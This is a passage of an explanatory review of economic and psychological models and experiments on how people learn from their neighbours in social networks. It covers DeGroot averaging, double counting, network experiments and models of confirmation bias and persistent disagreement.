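The loss was greater when the informed households were close together. Twenty pieces of evidence in three neighbourhoods were worth only about 13, a loss of 34.4%. People at the edge of an informed cluster pass their evidence to people outside it, while those inside mostly talk to others who already have an opinion. In an example with 300 people on a ring, eight informed people in two clusters had signals that averaged 0.375, but the group settled at about 0.75 because the people at the edges had mostly high signals. A lender or agricultural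 adviser who informs only village leaders may cause the same problem, since leaders tend to know one another. The simulations show what would happen if villagers followed the rule, and don't measure what villagers came to believe.

### Forgetting where opinions came from

The DeGroot rule can look arbitrary, since people could depart from Bayes' rule in many other ways. *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018) instead starts from imperfect recall, the assumption that people treat their neighbours' current beliefs as containing all the relevant information and ignore how or why those beliefs were formed.

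They add three conditions. Renaming the possible states makes no difference to how people learn. When a neighbour becomes more confident in one possibility, so does the listener. And how a person divides her belief between any two possibilities depends only on how she and her neighbours divided theirs between the same two. If there are at least three possible states, these assumptions allow only one kind of rule, which adds up log-odds:

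new log-odds = log-odds from one's own new signal + weighted sum of one's own and neighbours' log-odds

DeGroot's averaging of probabilities violates the third condition. It follows instead from the assumption that a person's belief in each possibility depends only on her own and her neighbours' beliefs in that possibility.

The strongest defence of such rules is in an earlier draft, *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*. There, Molavi and colleagues conclude that the log-odds form follows whenever imperfect recall is people's only departure from perfect reasoning. The published version is more cautious, showing that perfect reasoners meet the other three conditions in certain networks, such as those where anyone whose information can reach a person by two separate routes is her direct neighbour.

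People with imperfect recall can still learn the truth. In Molavi and colleagues' model, people get new signals in every round, so the group can correct early errors. Whether it does depends on W, the sum of each person's weights. Each round multiplies the weight on all older signals by W. If W is 1, old and new signals count about equally, so evidence accumulates and everyone eventually learns the truth, provided that information can flow from each person to every other.

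If W is 1.1, signals from the first eight rounds always carry more than half of the weight, so misleading early signals can make everyone certain of a falsehood. If W is 0.9, signals from the last seven rounds always carry more than half of the weight, and people never become certain. If someone counts each neighbour's belief in full, as Eyster and Rabin's naive people do, her W is the number of people she hears, including herself.

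The weights must add up to exactly 1 for people to learn, and the draft describes the conditions for learning as "knife-edge". Even when the weights do add up to 1, people learn slowly. If every doctor gets a 70% signal in each round, her log-odds on the truth rise by an average of 0.34 per round in the long run, the same as for a doctor who talks to nobody. If eleven doctors shared their signals, each would gain 3.7 per round. Averaging makes each doctor's belief less noisy, but it doesn't make her surer when ten colleagues agree with her.

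### When people see only choices

The results are more negative when people see their neighbours' choices instead of their beliefs. *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks* (Mueller-Frank and Neri, 2021) studies a model in which everyone gets one signal at the start and then chooses between two options in every round, after seeing what their neighbours chose in the previous round. People learn by naive source attribution, as in Eyster and Rabin's line. The group succeeds if everyone ends up with the option that the first-round choices, taken together, favour. The paper shows that, except in highly asymmetric situations, the group fails for some first-round choices in every network where two people are more than four steps apart.

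Suppose eleven doctors sit in a ring, each with a signal that is right 70% of the time, and each sees only the doctors on either side. In the first round they follow their own signals, and six prescribe, five of them side by side and one with at least two refusers on each side. In every later round, each doctor naively does what the majority did last time among themselves and their two neighbours. The evidence slightly favours prescribing, but the isolated doctor is outnumbered and switches. From then on five doctors prescribe and six refuse, and nobody changes again. An onlooker who saw the whole ring would now wrongly conclude that the evidence favours refusing.

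A situation is highly asymmetric if a single first-round choice can show which option is right. If doctors refuse the treatment only after seeing a fatal reaction, one refusal is stronger evidence than any number of prescriptions. Each doctor should therefore copy any refusal she sees, which spreads the right choice through the whole network. Mueller-Frank and Neri find that simple fixed rules can succeed in every network only in these situations, and that the rule that succeeds is essentially naive source attribution.

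Under a strict standard for success, a single unlucky pattern of first choices counts as a failure, even if most patterns lead to the right answer. In work by Feldman and colleagues, people revise their choices one at a time by following the majority around them, and in large networks with few links per person they usually end up right.

Mueller-Frank and Neri also examine how much more sophisticated people would have to be for the group to succeed. Knowing the whole network and their neighbours' places in it isn't enough. But if people can also change their rule from round to round, the group can succeed whenever it contains a large enough circle of people who all see one another. Eleven are enough in a network of a thousand. They can use the pattern of their choices as a shared record of the first-round evidence, and then spread the answer. Nobody should expect an ordinary group of colleagues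 to coordinate this closely.

### Undoing some of the repetition

Some people notice only part of the repetition in what they hear, which places them between perfect reasoners and people who ignore it altogether. *Cognitively-constrained learning from neighbors* (Li and Tan, 2021) models people who keep track of what each neighbour already knew. They differ in depth of reasoning, meaning how many steps of other people's reasoning they can work through.

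Suppose three doctors, Ada, Ben and Cleo, all talk to one another, and only Ada has any evidence, a single favourable signal. If they are naive, they treat everything a colleague reports as new evidence, and by the sixth round each has counted Ada's signal 81 times. Slightly more sophisticated doctors treat only the change in a colleague's report as new. But when Ben becomes more confident because of Ada's report, Ada and Cleo mistake the change for new evidence and become more confident too, which raises Ben's confidence again. By the sixth round, each has counted the signal 21 times.

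A doctor with moderate depth works out what each colleague should now believe, given what they have all heard, and treats only the difference between that and the colleague's actual opinion as new information. Ada expects Ben and Cleo to become more confident after hearing from her. When their confidence rises as she expected, she learns nothing new, and everyone counts her signal once.

Li and Tan prove that moderate depth of reasoning is enough in social quilts, their name for networks of fully connected circles joined like the branches of a tree. The star of doctors around Ada is a social quilt, so moderately thoughtful people who shared their beliefs there would avoid the error that gives her a third of the influence. People who look only at changes may come to believe something false in any network, however many signals arrive, but they make far fewer errors per round than naive people.

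Every network also has a depth beyond which further reasoning doesn't help a person. Li and Tan find that this limit is often low in real networks, including a high school friendship network. The remaining errors come from what people don't know about the network. Suppose Ada talks to Ben and Cleo, who both talk to Dan, and there are no other links. Dan hears Ada's evidence from both of them. If he knows only his own neighbours and the links among them, he can't tell that it is the same evidence, however carefully he thinks. He could count it once if Ben and Cleo told him where it came from. Li and Tan note that perfect reasoners who know the network learn correctly when messages name the source of each signal.

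## How people update in experimental networks

The DeGroot rule and full Bayesian reasoning can lead the same group to different answers. Economists have run laboratory experiments on networks to find out which is closer to what people do. In most of these experiments, one of two states, say white or blue, is chosen at random, and each participant gets one private signal about the state and guesses which it is. In every later round she sees her neighbours' earlier guesses, but not their signals, and guesses again. She earns more if her guess was right in a randomly chosen round, so she has an incentive to give her best guess every time.

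With yes-or-no guesses, the DeGroot rule becomes the local majority vote that the eleven doctors in a ring used. A Bayesian works out which signals could have produced everything she has seen. Both follow their own signal in round one and the local majority in round two, so their behaviour can differ only from round three. Suppose Ada sees seventeen colleagues and Ben sees only Ada. A Bayesian Ben copies Ada's second guess, because it reflects eighteen signals. A DeGroot Ben gives Ada's guess and his own one vote each, so if they disagree, the vote is tied and he has no reason to change his guess.

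### Groups of three and seven

Choi, Gale and Kariv published the first of these experiments in 2005. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) reviews it before reporting a much larger experiment. The 2005 experiment used groups of three and signals that were right two thirds of the time. Either everyone saw everyone, or two people saw only the third, or each person saw one other in a circle. In some games everyone had a signal, and in others each person had one with probability two thirds or one third. The Bayesian model fitted the guesses well once it allowed for random slips and for people taking one another's slips into account. This is a weak test of the DeGroot rule, though, because both models predict the same guesses when all three people see one another and all have signals.

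In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) put participants in groups of seven and chose three networks for which the two models make different predictions. Each signal had a five-in-seven chance of being right. The participants were 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. Everyone saw a drawing of the whole network and kept a record of their neighbours' past guesses. Games lasted six rounds on average.

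Some of the tests involve what Chandrasekhar and his co-authors call a clan, a group whose members each have at least as many links inside it as outside. Suppose three doctors all know one another and none has more than two other contacts. If all three choose the wrong answer, each sees three votes for it, counting her own, and at most two against. Under the DeGroot rule they never change their minds, whatever the rest of the network learns. A Bayesian might change her mind, because an outsider who keeps disagreeing has probably heard from other people.

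| Behaviour | Bayesian prediction | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clan stays with a wrong answer that Bayesians would have left | 0% | 95% | 30% |
| A person fails to copy a better-informed neighbour | 0% | 83% | 55% |
| A person who could work out the majority of signals abandons it when the DeGroot rule says to | 0% | 95% | 60% |
| A person responds to a neighbour who can have nothing new to tell | 0% | 93% | 61% |

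The villagers behaved almost exactly as the DeGroot rule predicts, while the students fell between that rule and Bayesian updating. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that a mixed group with 10% Bayesians would best explain the villagers' guesses, and one with 50% would best explain the students'. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, so the gap between the two populations is only about 1.8 times its standard error. Some of the rates for students are also based on few cases, such as 33 for the clans.

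The estimates also assume that people don't allow for one another's mistakes. Choi and his co-authors allowed for mistakes among three people, but doing so for seven is impossible in practice. If the calculation for six rounds took one second without mistakes, it would take 377 million years with them. However, a model without mistakes doesn't specify what a Bayesian should believe when she sees a guess that no careful person would have made. By the fourth round, someone had seen such a guess in 58% of sessions.

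One of the four tests may also have counted some correct decisions not to copy a neighbour as mistakes. The original paper held that a person should copy any neighbour who sees everyone she sees and more. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) gives a stricter condition. Suppose Ben knows Ada and Cleo, and Ada knows both of them and others. If Cleo also has a contact whom Ada doesn't know, that contact's news reaches Ben and Ada through Cleo at the same time, so Ada's last guess can't yet reflect it. Ben should copy Ada only if she is better informed than Cleo too.

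Grimm and Mengel's *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks* (2020) also used groups of seven, arranged in a star, a circle or a kite, but with much weaker signals, which were right four times in seven. Some participants knew only who their neighbours were, some also knew how many links people had, and some saw the whole network. This knowledge changed the share of correct guesses. The DeGroot rule predicts no such change, because it uses only the neighbours' last guesses. The rule still matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian model did, but each correctly predicted only 25% to 30% of the beliefs groups settled on.

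Grimm and Mengel therefore proposed an adjusted rule in which a person weights all her neighbours equally, but gives more weight to her own opinion the more her neighbours are linked to one another. This is a crude correction for double counting. The adjusted rule did better than both standard models in two further networks they tested in the laboratory.

### Groups of eighteen

Agranov, Gillen and Persitz ran games in groups of 18 with 833 participants at four universities in the United States and Israel. Signals were right 70% of the time. Everyone saw the whole network and all their neighbours' past guesses on screen, so nobody had to rely on memory. A game ended when no one had changed their guess for three rounds. Agranov and colleagues count a guess as right if it matches the majority of the 18 signals, so a group that combined its signals perfectly could always score 100%.

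They compared a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone, with six sparser ones. Three of these had one central person linked to everybody. The other 17 people were either unconnected to one another (a star), divided into small circles of colleagues, or split into a core of eight who all knew one another and nine outsiders who knew only the central person. The remaining three networks had no central person. One had a core of nine, each linked to a different outsider. The other two each had a pair of nine-person cores, joined by one link in one network and three in the other.

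Bayesians should aggregate information perfectly in any network with a single central person who sees everyone's first guess. She announces the majority guess in round two, and everyone copies her in round three. Under the DeGroot rule, people give her guess the same weight as any other neighbour's, so close-knit groups settle on their local majority before the overall majority can reach them through her.

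Even Bayesians can reach the wrong answer in a network without a centre. If six of the nine core members have white signals, while the other three and all nine outsiders have blue ones, each core member sees six whites and at most four blues. She therefore says white, and her outsider copies her. All 18 end up wrong, although the signals favour blue by twelve to six.

People did best in the complete network, where a majority ended up wrong in only one of 38 games. Even there, their guesses were far from perfect, though both models predict that everyone is right from round two. The networks of cores did as well as the complete network when at least 14 signals were right, but often failed when the signals were close to a tie. Networks with a single centre did about as well as the complete network when signals were nearly tied, but did no better when most signals were right. Guesses changed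 little after round three in any network.

Agranov and colleagues trace these shortfalls to two habits, which they call behavioural frictions. The first is under-reaction. In round two, people whose guess matched the local majority nearly always kept it, but people in the minority often kept theirs too. The second is under-imitation. In round three, people who disagreed with a better-informed neighbour usually did not copy her guess.

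| Network | Outnumbered people who changed in round two | People who copied a better-informed neighbour they disagreed with in round three |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 62% | – |
| Star | 48% | 46% |
| Small circles around a centre | 54% | 36% |
| Core and outsiders around a centre | 35% | 43% of outsiders, 29% of core |
| Core, each member with one outsider | 58% | 60% |
| Two cores, one link | 57% | 21% |
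| Two cores, three links | 54% | 25% |

An average error rate can make under-reaction look like random carelessness. In the complete network, 87% of second guesses were right overall, but 98% of the people who only had to keep their first guess got it right, compared with 62% of those who had to change it. The overall error rate of 13% was almost the same as in the experiments with three and seven people, where the average may hide the same pattern.

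The centre's under-reaction can't explain why outsiders failed to copy her, though it might give other people good reason not to. An outsider has only her own signal and the centre's guesses to go on. Even if the centre has ignored everybody else, the centre's guess is as good as the outsider's own signal, and if the centre has paid any attention to the others, it is better. Agranov and colleagues calculate that, given how often centres failed to switch, copying was the wrong choice only in rare cases, and only for core members who could see that almost nobody near them had made the same first guess as the centre.

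### Why one centre does badly

In experiments at MIT in the 1950s, groups of three to five people solved puzzles by passing written messages through slots in a wall. Centralised groups did better when all the facts had to reach one place. Those facts were certain, whereas the person at the centre of Agranov and colleagues' star networks had to weigh 18 unreliable signals, including her own, and the others had to trust that she had done so.

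Stronger evidence across the group doesn't make it easier for people in a star to overcome a wrong signal. In the complete network, a person with a wrong signal sees whether she is outnumbered by ten to eight or by sixteen to two. At the edge of a star, she sees only the centre's opposing guess, whatever the split. The centre sees the split, but her final accuracy didn't depend on it. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people in the complete network feel watched by others who have seen the same guesses, while a centre doesn't, but their data couldn't confirm this.

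They then repeated the games in the network with a core and outsiders around a centre, giving the centre no signal and everyone else the same signals as before. Everyone knew that the centre had none. Among 18 people, losing one signal does not in principle reduce the accuracy of the majority. With ties settled by a coin toss, the majority of 18 signals matches the truth 96% of the time, exactly as often as the majority of 17.

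The share of games in which most people ended up wrong fell from 12% to 7%, and the share in which everyone ended up right rose from 12% to 19%. Centres whose first guess was in the minority switched 90% of the time in round two, up from 59%. Centres without a signal ended up as accurate as those who had received a correct one. Outsiders who disagreed with the centre also became more likely to copy her, as did core members who were outnumbered by their neighbours. Core members who were in the local majority still rarely followed her.

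In the experiment, the centre lost her signal and the others learned that she had none, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated. The new sessions also took place online with students from one university, while Agranov and colleagues ran the original ones in laboratories elsewhere. Still, the results fit other signs that copying depends on trust. In the original games, outsiders who disagreed with a better-informed neighbour were 11 percentage points more likely to copy her if they had seen her change her guess, which showed that she was listening.

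### Conversations that name their sources

Participants in all these experiments could see guesses but couldn't ask what they were based on. In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) let people talk to each other. In May 2006, 789 students at a private American university had four days to answer three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. Each student received a suggested answer to every question, right with probability 57.5%, and won cinema tickets if all three final answers were correct. One student's success didn't reduce another's chances, so they had no reason to hide what they knew. Students also reported whom they had talked to.

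Talking improved students' answers. Among those with at least one reported conversation, 57% of suggestions and 67% of final answers were right. Students gave a direct conversation partner's suggestion about 40% as much weight as their own, and a secondhand suggestion about 11% as much. Suggestions from people three steps away had no measurable effect.

Mobius and colleagues used these weights to look for double counting. If people don't name their sources, double counting should give more weight to suggestions that arrive by several routes. The weight on direct partners was about the same whatever the number of mutual contacts, at 0.42 with none and 0.43 with four or more. The weight on people two steps away rose from 0.08 with one route to 0.41 with five or more. This rise could reflect double counting, but a suggestion with more routes is also more likely to arrive at all, because people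 pass on what they hear only about one time in five by Mobius and colleagues' estimate.

Unreliable transmission and double counting make different predictions about direct partners, whose suggestions always arrive. At the estimated rates, double counting would have raised the weight on a partner with four mutual contacts from 0.41 to 0.74. Mobius and colleagues fitted a model that allows any degree of double counting from none (0) to full (1). Their estimates were between 0 and 0.04, and even the least precise of them rules out full double counting.

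However, suggestions from partners a student had talked with more than once carried about 60% more weight, as persuasion bias predicts. The difference is only marginally significant, and students may have been more likely to list a conversation again if they remembered what they had heard in it.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Signal accuracy | What fitted better |
|---|---|---|---|
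| Choi, Gale and Kariv | 3 | 67% | Bayesian, with slips |
| Chandrasekhar and colleagues, villagers | 7 | 71% | DeGroot |
| Chandrasekhar and colleagues, students | 7 | 71% | About half of each |
| Grimm and Mengel | 7 | 57% | DeGroot, with more weight on oneself |
| Agranov and colleagues | 18 | 70% | Neither |
| Mobius and colleagues | 789 | 57.5% | Named sources |

Agranov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Syngjoo Choi and others with networks of 40 people and 70% signals, in which the DeGroot rule fitted much better than the Bayesian model. But none of these experiments changed the size of the group while keeping everything else the same, so they don't establish that people reason well in small groups and fall back on averaging in larger ones. Results also differed between the two experiments with seven people per network, and between the two populations in one of them.

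The evidence is strongest that population matters, because the villagers and the students in Chandrasekhar and colleagues' experiment followed the same protocol. But the two groups differed in country, in how closely staff supervised them and in the year they took part, as well as in education. Signal quality affects how predictable groups are, whatever rule people follow. Grimm and Mengel fixed the signals so that exactly four of the seven were right, and one careless first guess could therefore reverse the majority.

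Grimm and Mengel found that knowing the network helps people allow for overlapping information. The Treasure Hunt students had no map of who was talking to whom, but they could name their sources. Precise messages alone don't prevent double counting. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe an experiment by Corazzini and others in which four people passed one another exact numbers and still double-counted the early ones in their final estimates. Mobius and colleagues suspect that double counting returns when people discuss a topic so much that they lose track of who said what, but their experiment can't test this because information rarely travelled more than two steps.

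### What is left of the two models

How well a rule seems to fit also depends on how often it predicts that people will keep their current guess. Agranov and colleagues looked at 2,312 cases in which the DeGroot rule predicts that a member of a close-knit group will adopt the group's first majority guess and keep it. People did so 81% of the time overall, but the rate was 96% among those already in the majority and only 50% among those who had to change their guess.

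The 462 third-round guesses by students whose earlier guesses fit both models allow a sharper comparison. The students switched 2% of the time when neither model predicted a switch, 5% when only the DeGroot model did, 33% when only the Bayesian model did, and 42% when both did. They therefore paid some attention to who was better informed, as Bayesians do and DeGroot averagers don't, but most didn't switch even when both models predicted it. A mixture of the two types can't explain this, since both types would switch in that case.

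Giving more weight to one's own opinion doesn't make the DeGroot rule fit people's behaviour either. If each person changed her mind only when a fixed number of neighbours disagreed with her, the largest number she ever resisted should be smaller than the smallest number that ever changed her mind. That was true of only 65 of the 398 people for whom Agranov and colleagues could check it. Grimm and Mengel's adjusted rule fails for the centre of a star. None of her neighbours are linked to one another, so the rule predicts that she will weigh everyone's opinion equally and switch whenever she is outnumbered, but outnumbered centres switched only about half the time.

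Agranov and colleagues suggest that people may find changing their minds unpleasant, and so do it only if it raises their chance of being right by more than some amount c. The average player in Weizsäcker's cascade data, who needed odds of 2 to 1 against her own signal before going against it, would have a c of about a third. That is far too small to explain choices in the complete network. There, if first guesses reflect signals, even a ten-to-eight split makes the majority 84.5% likely to be right, so an outnumbered person who switches gains 69 percentage points. Yet 38% did not switch. Either the discomfort is very large for some people or, as Agranov and colleagues propose, it changes with the evidence and with who is watching.

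Agranov and colleagues also sketch a rule of thumb that starts from the DeGroot majority vote, though they have not yet fitted it to their data. A person gives extra weight to her own last guess. She gives extra weight to a better-informed neighbour only if that neighbour changed her mind between the first two rounds. The weights cannot be fixed in advance because they depend on what the person has seen her neighbour do.

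## Bias towards what one already believes

Many people in Agranov and colleagues' networks kept their first guess after seeing that most of their neighbours disagreed. People can hold on to a belief in several ways, and not all of them are mistakes. Suppose Ada is 70% sure that a new treatment works, then sees an unfavourable result from a type of test that is right 60% of the time.

If she follows Bayes' rule, the result subtracts 0.41 from her log-odds and leaves her 61% sure. A sceptical colleague who started at 30% subtracts the same amount and ends at 22%. They still disagree only because they started from different priors, and neither has made an error. Each new result moves both in the same direction, and enough results will bring both close to the truth.

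Ada might instead misread the unfavourable result as favourable, which would make her 78% sure. This is an error because her prior counts twice, once as her starting point and once in how she read the evidence. Or she might dismiss the result as too unlikely to be true and stay at 70%. That is also an error unless she has a real reason to doubt the result, such as a sign of a recording mistake. Finally, she might listen to her colleagues every week but mix some of her first opinion back in each time. If she hears them accurately, this gives her first opinion too much weight, because her current opinion already contains it. If she hears them inaccurately, mixing it back in can be sensible.

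Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for both misreading or dismissing evidence against one's beliefs and seeking out evidence for them. Motivated reasoning is a related habit of believing something partly because it is pleasant or suits one's politics.

### Misreading contrary evidence

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who receives an endless series of signals. She correctly reads every signal that supports the hypothesis she currently thinks more likely, but misreads each contrary signal, with probability q, as supporting it. She doesn't know that she misreads signals, and otherwise applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

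Suppose the treatment works, signals are right 60% of the time, and Ada currently believes that it fails. Of the signals she receives, 40% wrongly agree with her, and she misreads a share q of the other 60%. She therefore sees support for her belief with probability

0.4 + 0.6q

which is more than half if q is above 1/6. Beyond that point, new evidence makes her surer of her mistake on average, and she may never give it up. If q is 1/6 or less, she always abandons the false belief eventually and ends up certain of the truth. For signals that are right with probability θ, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2θ), or 29% for the 70% signals of earlier sections.

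Rabin and Schrag calculated how often such a person ends up certain of the falsehood. These are their figures for 60% signals.

| Chance of misreading a contrary signal | Starting from even odds | Starting 60% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 or less | 0% | 0% |
| 1/4 | 18% | 32% |
| 1/3 | 26% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 34% | 72% |
| 3/4 | 38% | 89% |

Weak evidence makes this worse. If signals are right only 55% of the time, someone who starts 60% sure of the falsehood and misreads a third of contrary signals keeps her mistake forever in 79% of cases. Discarding contrary signals does less damage than misreading them, because a misread signal counts as support for the falsehood. If signals are right 60% of the time, Ada would have to discard more than a third of contrary signals before her mistake could last forever, which is twice the threshold for misreading.

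How much this harms a group depends on what its members believe at the start. Suppose eleven doctors each study their own evidence and misread a third of the signals that contradict what they already believe. If they start out thinking the truth and the falsehood equally likely, about a quarter of them end up certain of the falsehood, but they make these errors independently, so a majority vote is right 96% of the time. If all eleven start 60% sure of the falsehood, the vote is right only 48% of the time.

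A colleague who knows about the bias can partly correct for it. If the colleague knows only which side Ada is on, the colleague should still think that side more likely, but usually with less confidence than Ada has. If Ada has only just changed her mind, the colleague should be more confident in her new view than she is, because she was misreading evidence for it while she still held the old one. A colleague who also knows how sure Ada is should sometimes conclude that Ada is probably wrong. If each signal is right 60% of the time and Ada misreads half of those that contradict her view, this happens in 27% of cases after 50 signals.

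### When rejecting evidence helps the group

People in Rabin and Schrag's model receive evidence whatever they believe. But a doctor who has given up on a treatment stops prescribing it, so she produces no more evidence about it. Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, simulated groups with this problem.

In medical terms, their groups choose between treatment B, which cures 50% of patients, and treatment A, which cures 49.9%. For each treatment, a doctor keeps a count of successes, α, and failures, β, and expects it to work with frequency α/(α + β). She starts with random counts between 0 and 4, so she is easy to persuade at first. In every round, she gives 1,000 patients the treatment she thinks better and sends the result to her neighbours. She adds her own result to her counts and then considers each neighbour's report. She works out λ, the probability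 that she would have given to exactly that result, and accepts the report with probability

λ^t

where t is the strength of her bias. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the report 56% of the time when t is 0.25 and 32% of the time when t is 0.5. When t is 0, she accepts everything. She ignores the reports she rejects, and the rounds continue until everyone prefers the same treatment.

The choice is hard because the cure rate among 1,000 patients typically differs from the true rate by 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the difference between the treatments. In an unbiased group, a run of bad luck with B can persuade everyone to prescribe A, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show B is better. Biased doctors who prefer B reject some of the bad reports and keep prescribing it, so the group has more time to discover that B is better.

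Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. Groups agreed on B more often as t rose, whether the doctors were linked in a circle, to everyone or at random. When t was 0.25, 76% of groups of four chose correctly, compared with 88% of groups of six and 99.7% of groups of 25.

Gabriel and O'Connor got a different result when they made the bias stronger by having doctors discard every report they would have considered less probable than a fixed cutoff. Supporters of A and B could then end up rejecting everything the other side reported, which left the group permanently split. This happened more often with stricter cutoffs, and almost always in groups of six with the strictest ones. On average, fewer doctors held the right belief, although very mild cutoffs sometimes helped slightly.

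### What the benefit depends on

The benefit remains if doctors look only at which treatment a report favours and ignore the exact numbers. It also remains if doctors can reject their own results as well, a change that raised the success rate of groups of four from 76% to 82%. But the bias makes little difference when the group is large, each sample is large or the treatments differ more, because most groups then choose correctly without it.

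The gain also takes time. In Gabriel and O'Connor's *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, a later chapter about the same model, every unbiased group had agreed within 10,000 rounds. When t was 0.75, up to 5% of groups still hadn't agreed after 30,000 rounds. A moderately biased group that stopped before agreeing would be divided, much like a strongly biased one.

Even the moderate bias in this model makes doctors reject most reports, including many that agree with their beliefs. A report on 1,000 patients can have 1,001 different outcomes, so each is unlikely. A doctor who thinks all of them equally likely gives any report a probability of 0.1%, and when t is 0.25 she accepts it 18% of the time. A doctor who is certain that a treatment cures half of patients accepts a report of exactly 500 cures 40% of the time and a report of 450 cures 11% of the time. The bias therefore works partly like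 having fewer links, a comparison that Gabriel and O'Connor also make. They cite the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who had already shown that sparsely connected groups do better in models of this kind because early bad luck spreads less widely. Experiments with human groups by Mason and colleagues and by Derex and Boyd support his finding, but they don't show that biased members help.

Slowness helps only if the group uses the extra time to gather evidence it would otherwise have missed, as it does with mild condescension. *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (Gallo and Langtry, 2026) studies a group that can't do this, because all the evidence is in its members' first opinions. Members follow the DeGroot rule, repeatedly averaging their neighbours' opinions. Before the averaging starts, each member permanently stops listening to every neighbour whose first opinion is too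 far from her own and adds that neighbour's weight to the weight she gives herself.

Gallo and Langtry prove that, if people pay enough attention to themselves, this bias slows convergence in every network where links run both ways. Above some level of bias, people never reach consensus. The delay brings no new evidence, but it can change decisions that people make before their beliefs converge. Suppose most voters favour one candidate before they discuss the election, and would still do so once they had fully shared their information. Without the bias, that candidate would also win an election held at any point in between, but with it, people hear from an unrepresentative set of friends and the other candidate can win.

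### Rejecting what other people know

*Too Much Information & The Death of Political Consensus* (Cremin, 2023) adds motivated reasoners to a model in which people choose in turn. These reasoners interpret their own signals correctly but want one of the two answers to be true. They therefore start with a prior tilted towards that answer, and reject what they infer from others' choices if it points too strongly the other way.

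Suppose Ada would prefer the treatment to fail. Her prior that it works is 25%, and she rejects any record of earlier choices that alone would make an unbiased person more than 80% sure it works. Her own signal, which is right 70% of the time, is favourable. If the record alone would make an unbiased person 70% sure, Ada accepts it, ends up 64% sure and prescribes the treatment. If the record alone would make an unbiased person 95% sure, she rejects it and relies on her prior and her own signal. She is then only 44% sure and declines, so the stronger consensus makes her less likely to prescribe.

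This also harms unbiased people. If they see only a limited number of earlier choices, all of those choices may come from people who rejected the record, so they can't approach certainty. Cremin proves that unbiased people learn the truth only if the number of choices they see directly grows without limit. With ordinary rational people and unbounded signals, an indirect connection to ever more people is enough. If private evidence is informative enough, some people always choose differently from the rest, because no shared record can make everyone act alike.

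### Returning to one's first opinion

Under the DeGroot rule, people who stay in contact almost always end up agreeing. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed a rule that allows lasting disagreement. In every round, each person gives a fixed weight g to her first opinion and the remaining weight to the opinions around her.

Suppose Ada's first opinion is 0, Ben's is 1, and each listens only to the other. They stop moving when

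Ada = (1 − g) × Ben and Ben = g + (1 − g) × Ada

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that their final opinions differ by g/(2 − g). If g is 0.2, Ada settles at 0.44 and Ben at 0.56, so 11% of the original gap remains however long they talk. They lose very little accuracy as a result. If their first opinions were equally reliable, each final opinion is as accurate as 1.98 independent estimates, compared with 2 for a simple average.

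Banerjee and Compte (2022), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, argue that people have good reason to keep giving weight to their initial beliefs when they mishear one another. Suppose Ada and Ben both start with an estimate that 50% of patients recover. Each week, they each move to the average of their own figure and the one they hear from the other, but Ada always hears Ben's figure as one point too high. She moves to 50.5% in the first week, Ben moves towards her in the second, and she then mishears his new figure too. Their average rises by a quarter of a point a week, so it reaches 63% after a year and keeps rising. If each instead gives a weight of 0.2 to their first estimate and 0.8 to what they hear from the other, Ada settles at 52.2% and Ben at 51.8%.

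In Banerjee and Compte's model, each person chooses how much weight to keep on her initial opinion so that her long-run opinion is as accurate as possible, on average over many questions. If nobody mishears, the best weight is zero and the group combines its evidence perfectly. If there is any persistent error in what people hear, zero is a bad choice, because when everyone makes it, opinions drift without limit and each person would do better to ignore everyone else.

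Even a small error in what people hear justifies giving substantial weight to their first opinions. Suppose this error has only a thousandth of the variance of the error in the first opinions. Two people who each choose what is best for themselves give their first opinions a weight of about 0.12. Both would do better if they agreed on 0.21, which would make their final opinions as accurate as 1.95 independent estimates instead of 1.88. People choose too low a weight because part of the benefit goes to others. When Ada holds more firmly to her own evidence, she passes fewer errors back to Ben, and he learns more from her opinion.

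Too little attachment to first opinions can also divide a society into camps. Banerjee and Compte consider two large groups, such as supporters of two political parties, who have almost no contact with each other. Each group has a central person who gathers and passes on its members' opinions, so one mistake by that person shifts the whole group. If everyone halves the weight they put on their first opinions, and that weight was already at or below the best level for society, squared differences of opinion fall to about a quarter within each group and rise about fourfold between the groups.

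The argument assumes that people use the same weights forever. Ada and Ben could avoid almost all the trouble by averaging their figures once and then stopping. This is harder in a large network, because in one round each person learns only her neighbours' evidence.

### Sharing how to read the evidence

People also influence how others read evidence. In *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026), each person has a belief and an interpretation, which is the evidence they expect to see if each possibility is true. People pool beliefs with one set of contacts and interpretations with a possibly different set. Each person then uses the pooled interpretation to update their belief with a new private signal. Eventually everyone shares one interpretation, close to that of the people with the most influence over interpretations. Everyone then becomes certain of whichever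 possibility best fits the population's combined evidence under that interpretation.

In one example, 70% of people have received a vaccine. In each of two communities, 40% of severe cases are among vaccinated people, which means the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. The first community expects vaccinated people to make up 30% of severe cases if the vaccine works and 70% if it doesn't, so it correctly concludes that the vaccine works. The second expects 5% if the vaccine works and 80% if it doesn't. Under those expectations, each vaccinated case is 16 times as likely if the vaccine fails, while each unvaccinated case is only about five times as likely if it works. The second community therefore wrongly concludes that the vaccine doesn't work.

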